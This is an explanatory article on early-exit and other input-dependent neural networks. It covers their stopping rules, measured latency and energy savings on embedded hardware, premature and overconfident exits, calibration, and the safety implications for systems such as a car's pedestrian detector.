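# Input-dependent computation in neural networks: energy savings and safety in deployment

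## What is input-dependent computation, and why can it affect safety?

A neural network is a sequence of mathematical operations, arranged in layers, that turns an input such as a camera image into an output such as the positions of the pedestrians in it. Training sets the numerical weights in the layers. During inference, the network uses those fixed weights to compute an output for a new input. Most networks perform the same operations for every input, so a picture of an empty road passes through the same layers as a picture of a crowded crossing at night and takes about as much computation.

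Input-dependent computation is inference in which the operations actually executed depend on the particular input, while the weights stay fixed. Engineers use it to spend less time and energy on easy inputs. Researchers also call it dynamic or adaptive inference, and the idea is older than deep learning: Han, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Neural Networks*, trace it to systems that combined several models and ran only some of them on each input. It is attractive because many inputs really are easy. Small networks can correctly classify most of the pictures even in ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, according to Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues (2020), in *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?*

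Input-dependent computation can be a problem in a car or an aircraft because the time a network takes to produce an output and the amount of the network that contributes to it both vary with the input, whereas they are constant in an ordinary network.

### How an early exit works

An early exit is a small classifier, typically one or two layers deep, attached partway through a network. It turns the features computed so far into a complete prediction with a confidence score between 0 and 1. In image classification, this score is often the probability of the top class. If the score reaches a set value, called the exit threshold, inference stops at that exit.

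Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, give the rule in exact form. Take a network with L outputs, the last of which is the ordinary final layer. Write cₗ(x) for the confidence at exit l on input x, and λ for the threshold. The input then leaves at exit

e(x) = min { l ∈ {1, …, L − 1} : cₗ(x) ≥ λ }, or e(x) = L if no early exit reaches λ.

The network outputs the prediction of the first early exit whose confidence reaches the threshold, or the final layer's prediction if none does. Suppose a network has two early exits and a threshold of 0.9. If the first exit's confidence is 0.62 and the second's is 0.93, the network outputs the second exit's prediction and skips the remaining layers. If the second exit's confidence were 0.85 instead, the network would output the final layer's prediction, however low its confidence, because the final layer has no threshold.

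Some designs measure uncertainty instead of confidence and stop when it falls low enough. The usual measure is entropy, which is highest when the network assigns equal probability to every class.

A developer can change λ after training without changing the weights. Lowering it makes more inputs exit early, which saves more computation but generally makes predictions worse. The rule only compares λ with a number that the network itself produces, and does not check whether the prediction is correct. Jazbec and colleagues warn that confidence at the exits can fluctuate and can be badly calibrated, so predictions with a score of 0.9 may not be right 90% of the time.

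Exits can also waste computation, because the work done in an exit's branch is lost if the input does not leave there. Guidez, Alpou and colleagues (2025) point this out in *ERDE* and therefore keep their own exit branches very shallow.

### Other ways to do less work

A cascade is a sequence of models, usually ordered from least to most computation, in which each model after the first runs only if the previous one has low confidence in its answer. In *IDK Cascades* (2017), each model has an additional "I don't know" class, and inputs assigned to that class go on to a model that uses more computation. Cascades repeat work because each model starts again from the raw input, whereas a network with early exits reuses the features it has already computed.

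Layer skipping leaves out layers in the middle of the network and still runs the later ones. A small gate before each layer computes a 0 or a 1 from the current features. If the gate outputs 0, the network skips that layer and passes the features on unchanged. This gives finer control than early exits but creates many more possible paths. A network with two early exits has three paths, while one with independent gates on 24 layers has up to 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, which makes testing and timing them difficult.

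Vision transformers, a common type of image network, cut a picture into patches and represent each patch as a token. DynamicViT removes unimportant tokens in stages, so later layers have less to process. In mixture-of-experts networks, layers contain parallel sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation only with what Han and colleagues call "hard" routing, in which an expert with zero weight does not run. The older "soft" routing runs every expert and only weights the results differently.

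A system can also set its compute budget while it is running. *SlackDrive* (2026), a method for automated driving, first measures the speed and planning quality of a few budgets. Before each pass through the network, it picks the best budget that recent latency measurements allow. The choice depends on the computer's load, so two identical images can receive different amounts of computation. Strictly speaking, this is adaptation to the environment, and Jazbec and colleagues distinguish such "anytime" schemes from exits triggered by the model's own confidence. But both can use the same mechanism, since a network with early exits can stop because an image is easy or because the battery is low.

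### Smaller networks, and networks that only look adaptive

Pruning and quantisation also make networks more efficient, and they are easy to confuse with the methods above. *Frugal Machine Learning for Energy-efficient, and Resource-aware Artificial Intelligence* (Violos, Diamanti and colleagues, 2025) lists dynamic networks alongside them as forms of model compression. Pruning usually removes weights or whole filters that contribute little. Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits, for instance as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point values. Both can introduce errors, but in their ordinary form they are applied before deployment. The same compressed network then processes every input, and a developer can test and time that one network. A fair evaluation of an adaptive network therefore compares it with a static baseline, meaning a comparable network that performs the same computation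 on every input. A pruned or quantised network may be the strongest baseline available. *What Layers When* (2025) reports that its layer-skipping method can also be combined with both pruning and quantisation.

Other networks vary with the input and save nothing. Li, Shang and Luo (2026), in *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, published in July, studied models in which a small controller produces coefficients that rescale or mix the outputs of the layers. They argue that anyone who describes such a model as dynamic should answer three separate questions:

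- Do the coefficients vary with the input?
- Does the trained model depend on which coefficients go with which input?
- Does the model actually execute less?

A test for the second question records every coefficient the controller produces on a set of texts. It then switches the controller off and runs the same model again, with each coefficient replaced by one from a different text, one from another position in the same text, or a fixed average. If the predictions hardly get worse, the model was making little use of the variation in the coefficients.

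Li and colleagues applied the test to two kinds of language model. FeatureGate, their own design, scales the contribution of each of its 24 layers separately for every token. Across seven trained copies, replacing these scales with a fixed average for each layer raised the prediction error by only about 0.0013, while using one average for the whole network raised it by nearly 0.1. The model's performance therefore depended on weighting some layers more than others, but hardly on adjusting those weights to the text. In MUDDPythia, a public model with 1.4 billion parameters, using coefficients from another text raised the error from 2.87 to 4.77, so its performance depends heavily on matching the coefficients to the text.

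Yet both models execute every layer on every input. FeatureGate took 25.31 milliseconds (ms) per batch, 30.8 percent longer than the 19.36 ms for the same network without gates. This figure comes from one software implementation and one batch size, but FeatureGate would be slower in other setups too, because its controller adds operations and removes none. A much cruder model that always ran 15 of the 24 layers was 36.7 percent faster than the full network, though less accurate.

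A network brings savings only if the answer to the last question is yes, but a yes also brings the safety problems this kind of computation can cause. FeatureGate's layers have no shortened path that could give a wrong answer early. The second question still matters for a network that does skip work, because if a fixed pattern of skipping would work as well, a static network can offer the same saving without the variable running time.

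### An invented example: the pedestrian detector

In an invented example, the static version of a car's pedestrian detector takes 20 ms for each camera frame. The adaptive version has one early exit, which it reaches after 6 ms and which takes another 2 ms to run. On 70 percent of frames, the confidence reaches the threshold and the answer is ready after 8 ms. The other 30 percent go through the remaining 14 ms of the network and finish after 22 ms.

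| | Static detector | Adaptive detector |
|---|---|---|
| Frames that stop at the exit | none | 70 percent, 8 ms each |
| Frames that run to the end | all, 20 ms each | 30 percent, 22 ms each |
| Mean time per frame | 20 ms | 12.2 ms |
| Slowest frames | 20 ms | 22 ms |

The mean is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 22 = 12.2 ms, which is 39 percent less than the static detector takes. This saving depends on the mix of frames as well as on the network. If fewer than one frame in seven stopped at the exit, the adaptive detector would be slower on average than the static one.

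The slowest frames take the full path, which is the most computation an adaptive network can perform on one input, including all exits and decision steps. Here the full path is 10 percent longer than the static computation it replaced. The detector is now faster on average but slower in the worst case, and which of these matters depends on the car's requirements.

Latency is the time from when an input arrives to when the output is ready. Energy is the electrical energy that one inference consumes, in joules, and equals average power multiplied by running time. Neither follows directly from the number of operations. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) caution in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that memory traffic and software overheads can dominate the running time, so savings estimated from operation counts need to be measured on the real hardware. They also note that many object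 detectors end with non-maximum suppression, a clean-up step that discards overlapping boxes and takes longer when there are more of them. The running time of a detector with static layers can therefore still vary somewhat, although that of the invented detector does not.

A deadline is the time by which an output must be ready for the system to use it. Suppose the braking controller needs each result within 21 ms. The static detector always finishes 1 ms early. The adaptive detector finishes 13 ms early on most frames but 1 ms late on 30 percent of frames. Its mean time is far below 21 ms, but time saved on one frame cannot offset a delay on another, because each frame has its own deadline.

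Tail latency is the response time of the slowest inputs, for example the slowest 1 percent. *The Tail at Scale* (Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso, 2013) gives the standard example of a server that typically responds in 10 ms but takes a full second on one request in a hundred. The typical response time doesn't reflect those slow requests. If one frame in a hundred is slow to process, a camera that delivers 30 frames a second will produce a slow frame about every three seconds.

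Engineers observe tail latency, whereas worst-case execution time (WCET) is an upper bound on how long a task can take on given hardware, including on inputs nobody has tried. Engineers of hard real-time systems, in which every task must always finish by its deadline, use it to show that the whole schedule works. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) uses the term more strictly, for the true longest time, and treats the result of analysis as a safe bound above it. The distinction matters because the longest time seen in testing is generally below the true maximum, and the input that produces the maximum is usually unknown. For the adaptive detector, a bound has to cover the full path, even if frames rarely take it.

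### Three ways safety can suffer

An adaptive network can stop early with a wrong answer. Suppose a pedestrian is half hidden behind a parked van. The early exit detects nobody, with a confidence above the threshold, so the detector stops after 8 ms. The remaining layers would have detected the person. This is an added error, meaning one that the full network would not have made. Early predictions are usually worse than final ones on average, but sometimes an early exit is right where the last layer is wrong. Overall accuracy can therefore stay level while the adaptive network misses pedestrians that the full network would have detected.

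Gu and colleagues point out that a car that perceives a pedestrian one second late may be too late to act. An adaptive network is slowest on inputs for which its early exits produce low-confidence answers. If those inputs are also the dangerous scenes, such as a crowded crossing in the rain, delays will be most common when the car has the least time to react. Raising the confidence threshold for an early exit reduces the risk of a wrong early answer but sends more frames through the full network, so a developer has to check both errors and delays when setting it.

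**Outsiders can influence the running time.** It depends on the image, and other people can change what the camera records. Suppose somebody finds a poster pattern that keeps the exit's confidence just under the threshold. Every frame that shows the poster then takes 22 ms, 80 percent more than the earlier mean of 12.2 ms. The car loses the whole saving on these frames, and each takes 2 ms longer than it would without the exit. The detector may still find every pedestrian, in which case a monitor that checks only its accuracy would miss the slowdown.

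## How much time and energy does it save on real hardware?

On embedded devices, adaptive networks that lose no more than about four percentage points of accuracy have cut mean running time by 0 to about 60 percent compared with running the same network in full. Many of these savings are smaller when measured against a pruned or quantised static network.

### The expected cost

The mean cost of a network with early exits depends on where its inputs leave. Write pₗ for the share of inputs that leave at exit l, Bₗ for the cost of running the main network up to that exit, and Dₗ for the cost of the exit's own branch and its decision step. Then

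E[C] = Σₗ pₗ × (Bₗ + D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₗ)

The sum runs over all L outputs, and D is zero at the last one because there is nothing left to decide. An input that leaves at exit 3 has also gone through the branches at exits 1 and 2, so the sum includes those branches too. The unit can be milliseconds, joules or operations. *Hardware-Algorithm Co-Optimization of Early-Exit Neural Networks for Multi-Core Edge Accelerators* (2025) applies the same weighting to the product of energy and latency.

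If a share p of the frames stops early, the invented pedestrian detector takes 22 − 14p ms per frame on average. The exit adds 2 ms to every frame and saves 14 ms of later layers for each frame that stops there, so the average equals the static detector's 20 ms when p is 2/14, the one frame in seven given earlier. In general, a single exit saves time or energy only if the share of inputs leaving there exceeds the time or energy the exit uses divided by the amount the skipped layers would have used.

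A faster static baseline raises that share. If pruning produced an equally accurate static detector that took 15 ms, half of the frames would have to stop early for the adaptive detector to break even. Against a 12 ms detector, 71 percent would have to stop early, slightly more than the 70 percent in the example.

### Measurements on small computers

Khalilian, Aghapour and colleagues (2025), in *Early-Exit DNN Inference on HMPSoCs*, timed three image classifiers on the RK3399PRO, a chip that combines fast and slow processor cores with a graphics processor (GPU). The classifiers sorted small photographs into 100 classes. The researchers measured the time to each exit and calculated the means as above. The table compares the static version of each network with the early-exit version at a threshold of 0.6, each on the processor where its mean time was lowest. For ResNet50 and VGG16, the two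 versions were fastest on different processors.

| Network | Static | Early exits, mean | Early exits, slowest | Accuracy, full path → with exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 36.6 ms | 18.6 ms | 48.8 ms | 81.8% → 80.0% |
| ResNet50 | 160.1 ms | 98.0 ms | 272.6 ms | 83.7% → 83.6% |
| VGG16 | 56.8 ms | 45.7 ms | 66.4 ms | 73.0% → 70.4% |

With early exits, ResNet50 takes 39 percent less time on average than the static network and loses almost no accuracy, but a hard image takes 70 percent longer. Both results come from the exit branches, which in the two ResNets are complex enough to classify 78 and 86 percent of the images at the first exit, but are therefore slow to run. VGG16 has simple exits that add little time, but 64 percent of its images still go through the whole network.

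These averages hold only for clean photographs. At a threshold of 0.9, 55 percent of clean images left ResNet18 at the first exit. With some kinds of corruption, such as Gaussian noise, fewer than 10 percent did. If no images left at the middle exits, about 35 percent would have to leave at the first exit for the GPU version to match the static network's speed, so the network can easily be slower than the static one on noisy images.

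Khalilian and colleagues reduced the penalty by running the exit branches on other processors while the main network carried on. ResNet18's slowest images then took 35.3 ms, slightly less than in the static network, and the mean fell to 18.1 ms. ResNet50's slowest images still took 13 percent longer than in the static network. This approach keeps several processors busy, and some of the main network's work is wasted when an image exits early. The experiment measured latency but not energy, so it doesn't show how much energy the extra activity uses.

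In *Hierarchical adaptive control for real-time dynamic inference at the edge*, Daghero, Moghaddam and Kjærgaard (2026) measured energy with a power meter on the USB supply of a Raspberry Pi 4B. They put a few tiny classifiers in front of MobileNetV2, a compact image network. Each classifier recognises one class. It can accept an image as that class, reject it and pass it to the next classifier, or, if uncertain, send it straight to MobileNetV2. A controller switches the tiny classifiers on and off and reorders them as the mix of classes changes.

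On photographs of soil types, mean latency fell from 14.2 to 5.8 ms and energy from 18.1 to 6.3 millijoules (mJ) per image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, latency fell only from 33.7 to 28.3 ms and energy from 43.9 to 36.3 mJ. Both systems lost less than 4 percent accuracy. One tiny classifier takes only 0.44 ms, so on the soil images it saves as much time as it takes if it gives the final answer for about 3 percent of the inputs it receives.

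The controller limits the rise in latency when the inputs change. Daghero and colleagues took a soil class for which the system had no tiny classifier and made it five times as frequent. This created a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs met in use and those used for tuning. Latency rose from 5.7 to 9.8 ms without the controller but was 6.0 ms with it, because the system loaded a classifier for the common class. However, their only static baseline was MobileNetV2. A smaller network that also lost 4 percent accuracy might have achieved part of the saving.

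### Why fewer operations may not save as much time or energy

*Adaptive AI* (Crupi, Lamberti and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that energy use can fall by less than the number of operations. The researchers added three early exits to MobileNetV2 and ran it on the GAP9, a chip that draws less than a tenth of a watt. They measured the power draw of the chip and its external memory with a power profiler. At a threshold of 0.7, the network performed 41 percent fewer operations on average, but took 29 percent less time (35.0 instead of 49.3 ms) and used 24 percent less energy (1.6 instead of 2.1 mJ). Accuracy fell from 80.3 to 79.5 percent.

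Reaching the first exit takes only 11 percent of the full network's operations but 45 percent of its time and 43 percent of its energy. A likely reason is that early layers handle large feature maps, and the chip's arithmetic units sit idle while these are moved in and out of memory. *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2025) reports that moving feature maps accounts for 90 percent of the energy used by the image classifier GoogLeNet, and computation for only 10 percent.

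Idle power also reduces the saving. The GAP9 draws 17.4 milliwatts when idle, about 40 percent of its average power during inference. If it has to stay on until the next frame is due, it uses about 0.25 mJ during the 14.3 ms that the exits save, which roughly halves the energy saving. *On-Sensor Convolutional Neural Networks with Early-Exits* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a small network inside a motion sensor controls whether the main processor wakes. Even when the processor stayed asleep, the current fell by only 15 percent, because the processor still drew 3.8 milliamperes, down from 4.8.

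Running time also depends on how a network arranges its operations. Laroche and Miccini (2026), in *Does per-frame early exit pay?*, timed ten static networks for removing noise from speech on the STM32N6, a microcontroller with a neural accelerator. The time per million operations varied by a factor of 1.7. One network performed 21 percent more operations than another but ran 15 percent faster because it was wide and shallow. Each additional group of layers needs another accelerator launch, whereas extra width makes better use of an existing one.

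Setting weights or features to zero also saves computation in theory. In practice, it saves nothing unless the hardware and software skip the zeros, because ordinary hardware multiplies by zero as it would by any other number. Even with skipping, irregular patterns of zeros require extra indexing and can leave parts of the chip idle, according to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025).

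The decision step can take little time. In Laroche and Miccini's adaptive version, a small router chooses the depth before the main layers run. The router takes 26 microseconds per frame, and splitting the network into separately compiled pieces adds 2.2 percent to the latency. The split is necessary because most such accelerators accept only a fixed sequence of operations, so a program on the main processor has to select which piece to run next.

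Even a large energy saving in the network may be a small saving for the whole device. Jahanbazi, Ashraf and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Multi-Exit TinyML for Smart Zero-Energy Devices*, built a solar-powered person detector and measured 8.1 mJ for an inference that stops at the first exit and 13.4 mJ for one that continues to the second. Stopping early saves 39 percent of the inference energy, but taking and preparing the picture uses another 72.9 mJ, so the energy for the whole cycle would fall by only about 6 percent even if every image left at the first exit. A better switch for the camera's power supply saved 37.5 mJ, seven times as much as stopping early. The detector's reported saving of 29.6 percent over an earlier design includes that switch. *E4* (2025) likewise reports up to 46 percent less energy for video analysis, but this figure combines the savings from early exits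 with those from lower processor voltage and frequency.

Some published energy figures are estimated rather than measured. *Early Exiting U-Net for Efficient Processing on UAVs* (2026) scales the measured power of a different network by the number of operations, which gives 72 milliwatts for the early exit and 160 for the full network. The ratio between these figures is therefore just the ratio of the operation counts. Papanikolaou, Kontopoulos and Tserpes (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis on the Performance of Upper Confidence Bound Algorithms*, use a software estimate, which they consider sufficient for ranking ways to set the exit threshold. Neither method can establish how many joules a device will save.

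### Batches

Accelerators often process inputs in batches so that they can load each weight once and reuse it for several inputs. Early exits interfere with batching. Suppose the pedestrian detector processes eight frames at a time and releases the results together. If each frame independently has a 70 percent chance of stopping early, all eight do so in only 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent, of batches. In the other 94 percent, any frames that stop early must wait for at least one that doesn't.

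Releasing the easy results immediately solves only part of the problem, because the batch shrinks as inputs leave and the later layers run with much of the accelerator unused (Kouris, Venieris and colleagues, *Fluid Batching*, 2022). New inputs also have to wait until the old batch has finished. Small batches can add work too, because hardware processes matrices in tiles of fixed size and wastes operations when a tile is larger than the matrix (*Pagoda*, 2025).

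Kouris and colleagues address this problem by pausing a shrunken batch at an exit, bringing newly arrived inputs up to the same point and merging the two groups. Together with changes to the accelerator, this improved average latency by a factor of 1.97 over existing systems. A car that processes one frame at a time avoids the problem but loses the efficiency of batching.

### Compared with static compression

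Fernandez, Valdes and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI*, compared early exits with pruning and quantisation on the same boards. The table gives their results for ResNet-152, a large image classifier, on the processor cores of a Jetson Orin Nano. They tested quantisation both with fixed scaling factors and with factors recalculated for each image.

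| Version of ResNet-152 | Accuracy | Time for all test images | Images leaving early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.1% | 1,327 s | none |
| Early exit, tuned for accuracy | 89.1% | 1,332 s | 6% |
| Early exit, tuned for speed | 70.9% | 616 s | 79% |
| Pruned | 87.2% | 647 s | none |
| Quantised, recalculated scaling | 89.0% | 736 s | none |
| Quantised, fixed scaling | 84.3% | 627 s | none |
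| Fixed scaling and early exit, tuned for accuracy | 88.7% | 513 s | 2% |
| Fixed scaling and early exit, tuned for speed | 87.3% | 425 s | 30% |

At nearly equal accuracy, quantisation cuts the time by 45 percent, while the early exit saves no time. Pruning is almost as fast as the aggressive early exit and 16 points more accurate. The combination in the last two rows performs best. Even when only 2 percent of images exit early, it is faster and more accurate than the quantised network without exits, so most of its advantage must come from quantising the network in separate pieces. Raising that share to 30 percent cuts the time by a further 17 percent and lowers accuracy by 1.4 points.

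This comparison somewhat understates the potential of early exits, because Fernandez and colleagues froze the main network and trained only the exit branches. When Crupi and colleagues trained exits on a frozen network, their third exit classified 58.3 percent of images correctly. That rose to 77.8 percent when they trained all exits and the main network together. Better exits could classify more images without the steep loss in the table.

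Compact networks have less to gain from early exits, since they contain few layers that an easy image can skip. On a Raspberry Pi 5, ShuffleNet-V2 took 10.2 ms per image in its original form and 12.0 ms with one exit tuned for accuracy, although 37 percent of the images left early. Static compression can also fail. Quantisation with recalculated scaling reduced EfficientNet-B2's accuracy from 91 to 11 percent, and quantised versions of ResNet-152 ran more than three times slower on the Jetson's GPU, which could not execute many of the quantised layers.

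Early exits and quantisation can also save more energy together than either does alone. On the GAP9's general-purpose cores, Crupi and colleagues' full network used 9.3 mJ per image with 16-bit numbers. Early exits reduced this to 6.5 mJ, 8-bit quantisation to 6.0 mJ, and both together to 4.4 mJ. Running the quantised network on the chip's accelerator reduced it further, to 2.1 mJ without exits and 1.6 mJ with them. Cutting the network off at the third exit for every image also used 1.6 mJ, but was 1.7 points less accurate than the adaptive version. Crupi and colleagues did not test a static network that was narrower instead of shorter.

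Laroche and Miccini varied both width and depth, and the advantage of adapting to the input disappeared. At first, their adaptive speech network clearly outperformed static networks with the same number of operations. They then found that on nearly half of the frames, a deeper exit gave a worse result than the one before it. The router had been improving quality by avoiding harmful layers, in addition to saving computation on easy frames. After they retrained the exits to correct this and used each depth as a static network, the adaptive and static networks differed by less than 0.01 at equal computation on PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality. The networks scored about 2.7.

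On the microcontroller, one adaptive network took 1.47 ms per frame and scored 2.72, while a wider and shallower static one took 1.36 ms and scored 2.76. The adaptive design may do better on recordings with long pauses. In one example, the router sent 74 percent of the frames without speech through the path that required the least computation, against 12 percent of those with speech, and the adaptive network performed 59 percent fewer operations than the full network. Laroche and Miccini's test recordings contained mostly speech, so they don't show whether the adaptive network would do better than the best static one on recordings with long pauses.

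## Why do networks stop too early on inputs they get wrong?

A network stops too early when an exit gives a high probability to the wrong class. The stopping rule cannot prevent this, because it relies only on the exit's confidence. Running more layers would correct only some of these predictions, and on some inputs the later layers turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

### How an exit can be confident and wrong

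An exit computes one score per class, called a logit, from the features that reach it. The softmax function then converts the K logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / (exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_K))

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In a two-class problem, logits of 4 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.95, and so do logits of −10 and −13, even though the second pair may mean that the features match neither class.

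*Improving Prediction Certainty Estimation for Reliable Early Exiting via Null Space Projection* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another way information gets lost. An exit usually has far more features than classes, so the features can change in many ways that leave every logit unchanged. He, Zhang and colleagues argue that when the component of the features that doesn't affect the logits is large, it interferes with classification and should lower the confidence. Confidence computed from the logits alone can't reflect this component.

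Researchers measured how often language models stopped on wrong early predictions (the premature exiting rate) and how often they continued after correct ones (the delayed exiting rate). With the usual stopping rules, the premature rate was much higher. A higher threshold would lower the premature rate and raise the delayed rate, so the imbalance partly reflects how developers set thresholds. To reduce premature exits, the researchers added an artificial "unknown" class, whose logit grows with the share of the features that the other logits don't use. The network stops only when the probability of "unknown" is low. On a standard set of language tasks, this made inference 2.19 times as fast on average, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

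In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) counted the confident mistakes at each layer of BERT-large, a 24-layer language model. The model had to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. At the first three layers, most probabilities were close to 0.5. At the fourth, the model gave the wrong answer a probability above 0.7 on about 12 percent of the samples. An exit threshold of 0.7 would let all of these samples exit at that layer, and raising it to 0.9 would prevent only some of them from doing so.

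The full model would make some of these errors too, because it gets about 8 percent of such questions wrong. If both figures hold for the same questions, the full model would correct at least a third of the confident mistakes. In a second paper, *Know What You Don't Know*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) report that when an early layer assigns a film review to the wrong class with high confidence, later layers rarely correct it. Where this holds, stopping early usually saves time without adding an error.

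Confident mistakes also occur on images that look easy. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, put an exit after every layer of a vision transformer and tested it on a photograph of a snake with nothing distracting in the background. At a threshold of 0.75, the network stopped at the fifth layer and gave the image the wrong label.

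### More depth helps on average, but not on every input

Later layers combine simple features, such as edges, into more complex ones, so accuracy usually rises with depth. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) found that networks settle on their final prediction at a deeper layer for images that look harder. But some inputs get a correct prediction at an early layer and a wrong one later, which researchers call overthinking. *IDK Cascades* had already used the word to mean running large models on simple inputs. It found that about 48 percent of ImageNet images were easy enough for all six models it compared.

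In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) measured how much computation a network does after it has reached the correct label, and how often that label then becomes wrong. They took VGG-16, an image classifier already trained on small photographs in 200 classes, froze its weights and trained six exits on top. The table shows where each test image first received the correct label, and how many of those the final layer then got wrong.

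| Position, as share of full computation | First correct here (percent of all images) | Of these, wrong at the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 15 | 4 |
| 45% | 14 | 3 |
| 60% | 6 | 2 |
| 75% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 4 | 1 |
| Final layer | 4 | – |
| Never correct | 25 | – |

Only 4 percent of the images needed the final layer. Of every 100 images, the network misclassified 41, and at least one exit had the right answer for 16 of those. Across the networks and image sets in the study, errors where at least one exit was right made up as much as half of all errors.

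An ideal rule that stopped at the first correct answer would therefore raise VGG-16's accuracy from 59 to 75 percent. A real rule has to rely on confidence, and the correct predictions that later became wrong had an average confidence of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so most of them never reach the threshold. With the weights frozen, the best threshold recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to overthinking, raising it from 58.6 to 60.4 percent, even though the rule used the most confident of the seven predictions when none reached the threshold.

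Kaya and colleagues found that the first exits recognised typical examples of a class but failed when the subject was partly covered or far away. This matters for a pedestrian detector, because a person half hidden behind a van resembles the images that needed more layers. On 46 images, only the first exit was right, and many of these seemed to contain confusing details. In one, it recognised a banana by its overall shape, while the final layer responded to the exposed tip and classified the picture as ice cream.

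Developers can train or adjust a network so that its predictions change less from one exit to the next. *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (2023) tested two such adjustments. Both greatly reduced how often later exits replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, but they made it harder for later exits to correct an early mistake.

### Why extra layers can make a wrong answer look more certain

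*Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studied the loss at each exit. The loss for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability the exit gives the correct class. It is 0.1 when p is 0.9, 2.3 when p is 0.1 and 6.9 when p is 0.001, so it keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident.

The researchers trained image classifiers and their exits together by minimising a weighted sum of the losses at all exits. Suppose this sum is at most J and each early exit has weight γ. An early exit whose average loss exceeds ε adds more than γε to the sum, so there can be at most J/(γε) such exits. Püttschneider and colleagues prove that J does not grow with the network's depth, provided that a deep enough network could make the loss fall exponentially from layer to layer. They also prove that a well-trained network has some threshold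 at which every training image that leaves early gets the correct label.

The proof covers only training images. On new photographs from CIFAR-10, the average loss first fell with depth and then rose again, and none of the networks had its lowest loss at the final layer. In a network with 54 blocks of layers, correctly classified images ended with a loss close to zero. On images that the final layer misclassified, the probability of the wrong class kept growing.

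Stopping early adds no errors on those images, since the full network gets them wrong too. Running the remaining layers can do harm if the system has a fallback, such as slowing the car when a prediction is too uncertain. The later prediction is just as wrong but more confident, so it is less likely to trigger the fallback.

Networks with more exits also have more opportunities to stop on a wrong answer. Lowering the threshold reduced accuracy faster in networks with an exit after every block than in those with an exit after every sixth block.

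### Does better calibration help?

An exit is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin b by the number of predictions n_b in it:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a number T chosen on held-out data. With T = 2, the logits 4 and 1 become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.82. The predicted class stays the same. In a two-class problem, the ranking of inputs by confidence also stays the same, so temperature scaling at a single exit has the same effect as changing the threshold.

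An exit with low calibration error can still make dangerous mistakes, because calibration is averaged over all inputs with similar confidence. Suppose 1 frame in 100 shows a partly hidden pedestrian and the others show nobody. An exit too shallow to detect hidden pedestrians could output "nobody" for every frame with 0.99 confidence. It would be right 99 percent of the time and perfectly calibrated, but it would miss every pedestrian.

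In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) dispute the common assumption that better-calibrated exits make better stopping decisions. They first consider an extreme case in which every exit gives the exact probability of each class for each individual input. All exits would then make identical predictions, and there would be no reason to run the network past the first. Having several exits is useful only because their predictions differ, and calibrating each exit separately does not show whether a later one would do better on a particular input.

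Kubaty and colleagues argue that an ideal rule stops at an exit when that exit's prediction is correct, or when neither it nor any later exit would be correct. Stopping in the second case saves computation, because a calibrated network has low confidence on these inputs and would run them through every layer. A deployed network doesn't have the correct label, so they train a small additional network at each exit to estimate whether the ideal rule would stop there. The table shows results for MSDNet, an image classifier designed for early exits, on photographs in 100 classes.

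| Version of MSDNet | Accuracy at 25% of the computation | Accuracy at 50% | Mean ECE of the exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.38% | 75.01% | 0.21 |
| Calibrated | 71.92% | 75.30% | 0.02 |
| Trained to predict the ideal stop | 73.27% | 75.66% | 0.15 |

Calibration improved accuracy slightly, but the version with far worse calibration did better. In another test, making the calibrated exits overconfident by multiplying their temperatures by 0.3 also gave a better balance of accuracy and computation than leaving them calibrated.

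These results show that calibration is a poor guide to efficiency, but efficiency is different from safety. A high score under the new rule can mean either that the prediction is right or that the network cannot get it right. Both are good reasons to stop if the goal is to save computation. In a car, however, the second case should trigger a fallback, so a developer who used this rule would need a separate estimate of whether the prediction is correct.

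Mofakhami and colleagues replace the confidence threshold with an accuracy threshold. At each exit, the network stops if it classified a large enough share of held-out images with similar confidence correctly there. This helps because miscalibration differs between exits. In their eight-layer MSDNet, it grew with depth, although the later exits were more accurate. With the accuracy threshold, the large network classified 73.1 percent of images correctly in the same 100-class task, against 71.2 percent for a smaller MSDNet that ran in full and used at least as much computation. But the accuracy estimate still averages over all images with similar confidence, so a rare group, such as images of hidden pedestrians, has little effect on it.

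### Checking the confidence before stopping

In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, Bajpai and Hanawal add a small network that estimates how reliable the confidence at an exit is. They multiply the confidence by this estimate and compare the product with the threshold. If the confidence is 0.95 and the reliability is 0.6, the product is 0.57, so with a threshold of 0.7 the input continues through the network.

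Their method also adjusts the threshold during use. It chooses among ten values between 0.5 and 1, treating the choice as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the rewards. The reward is confidence times reliability at the exit, minus a penalty for each layer used. The program mostly picks the threshold with the best average reward so far, but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

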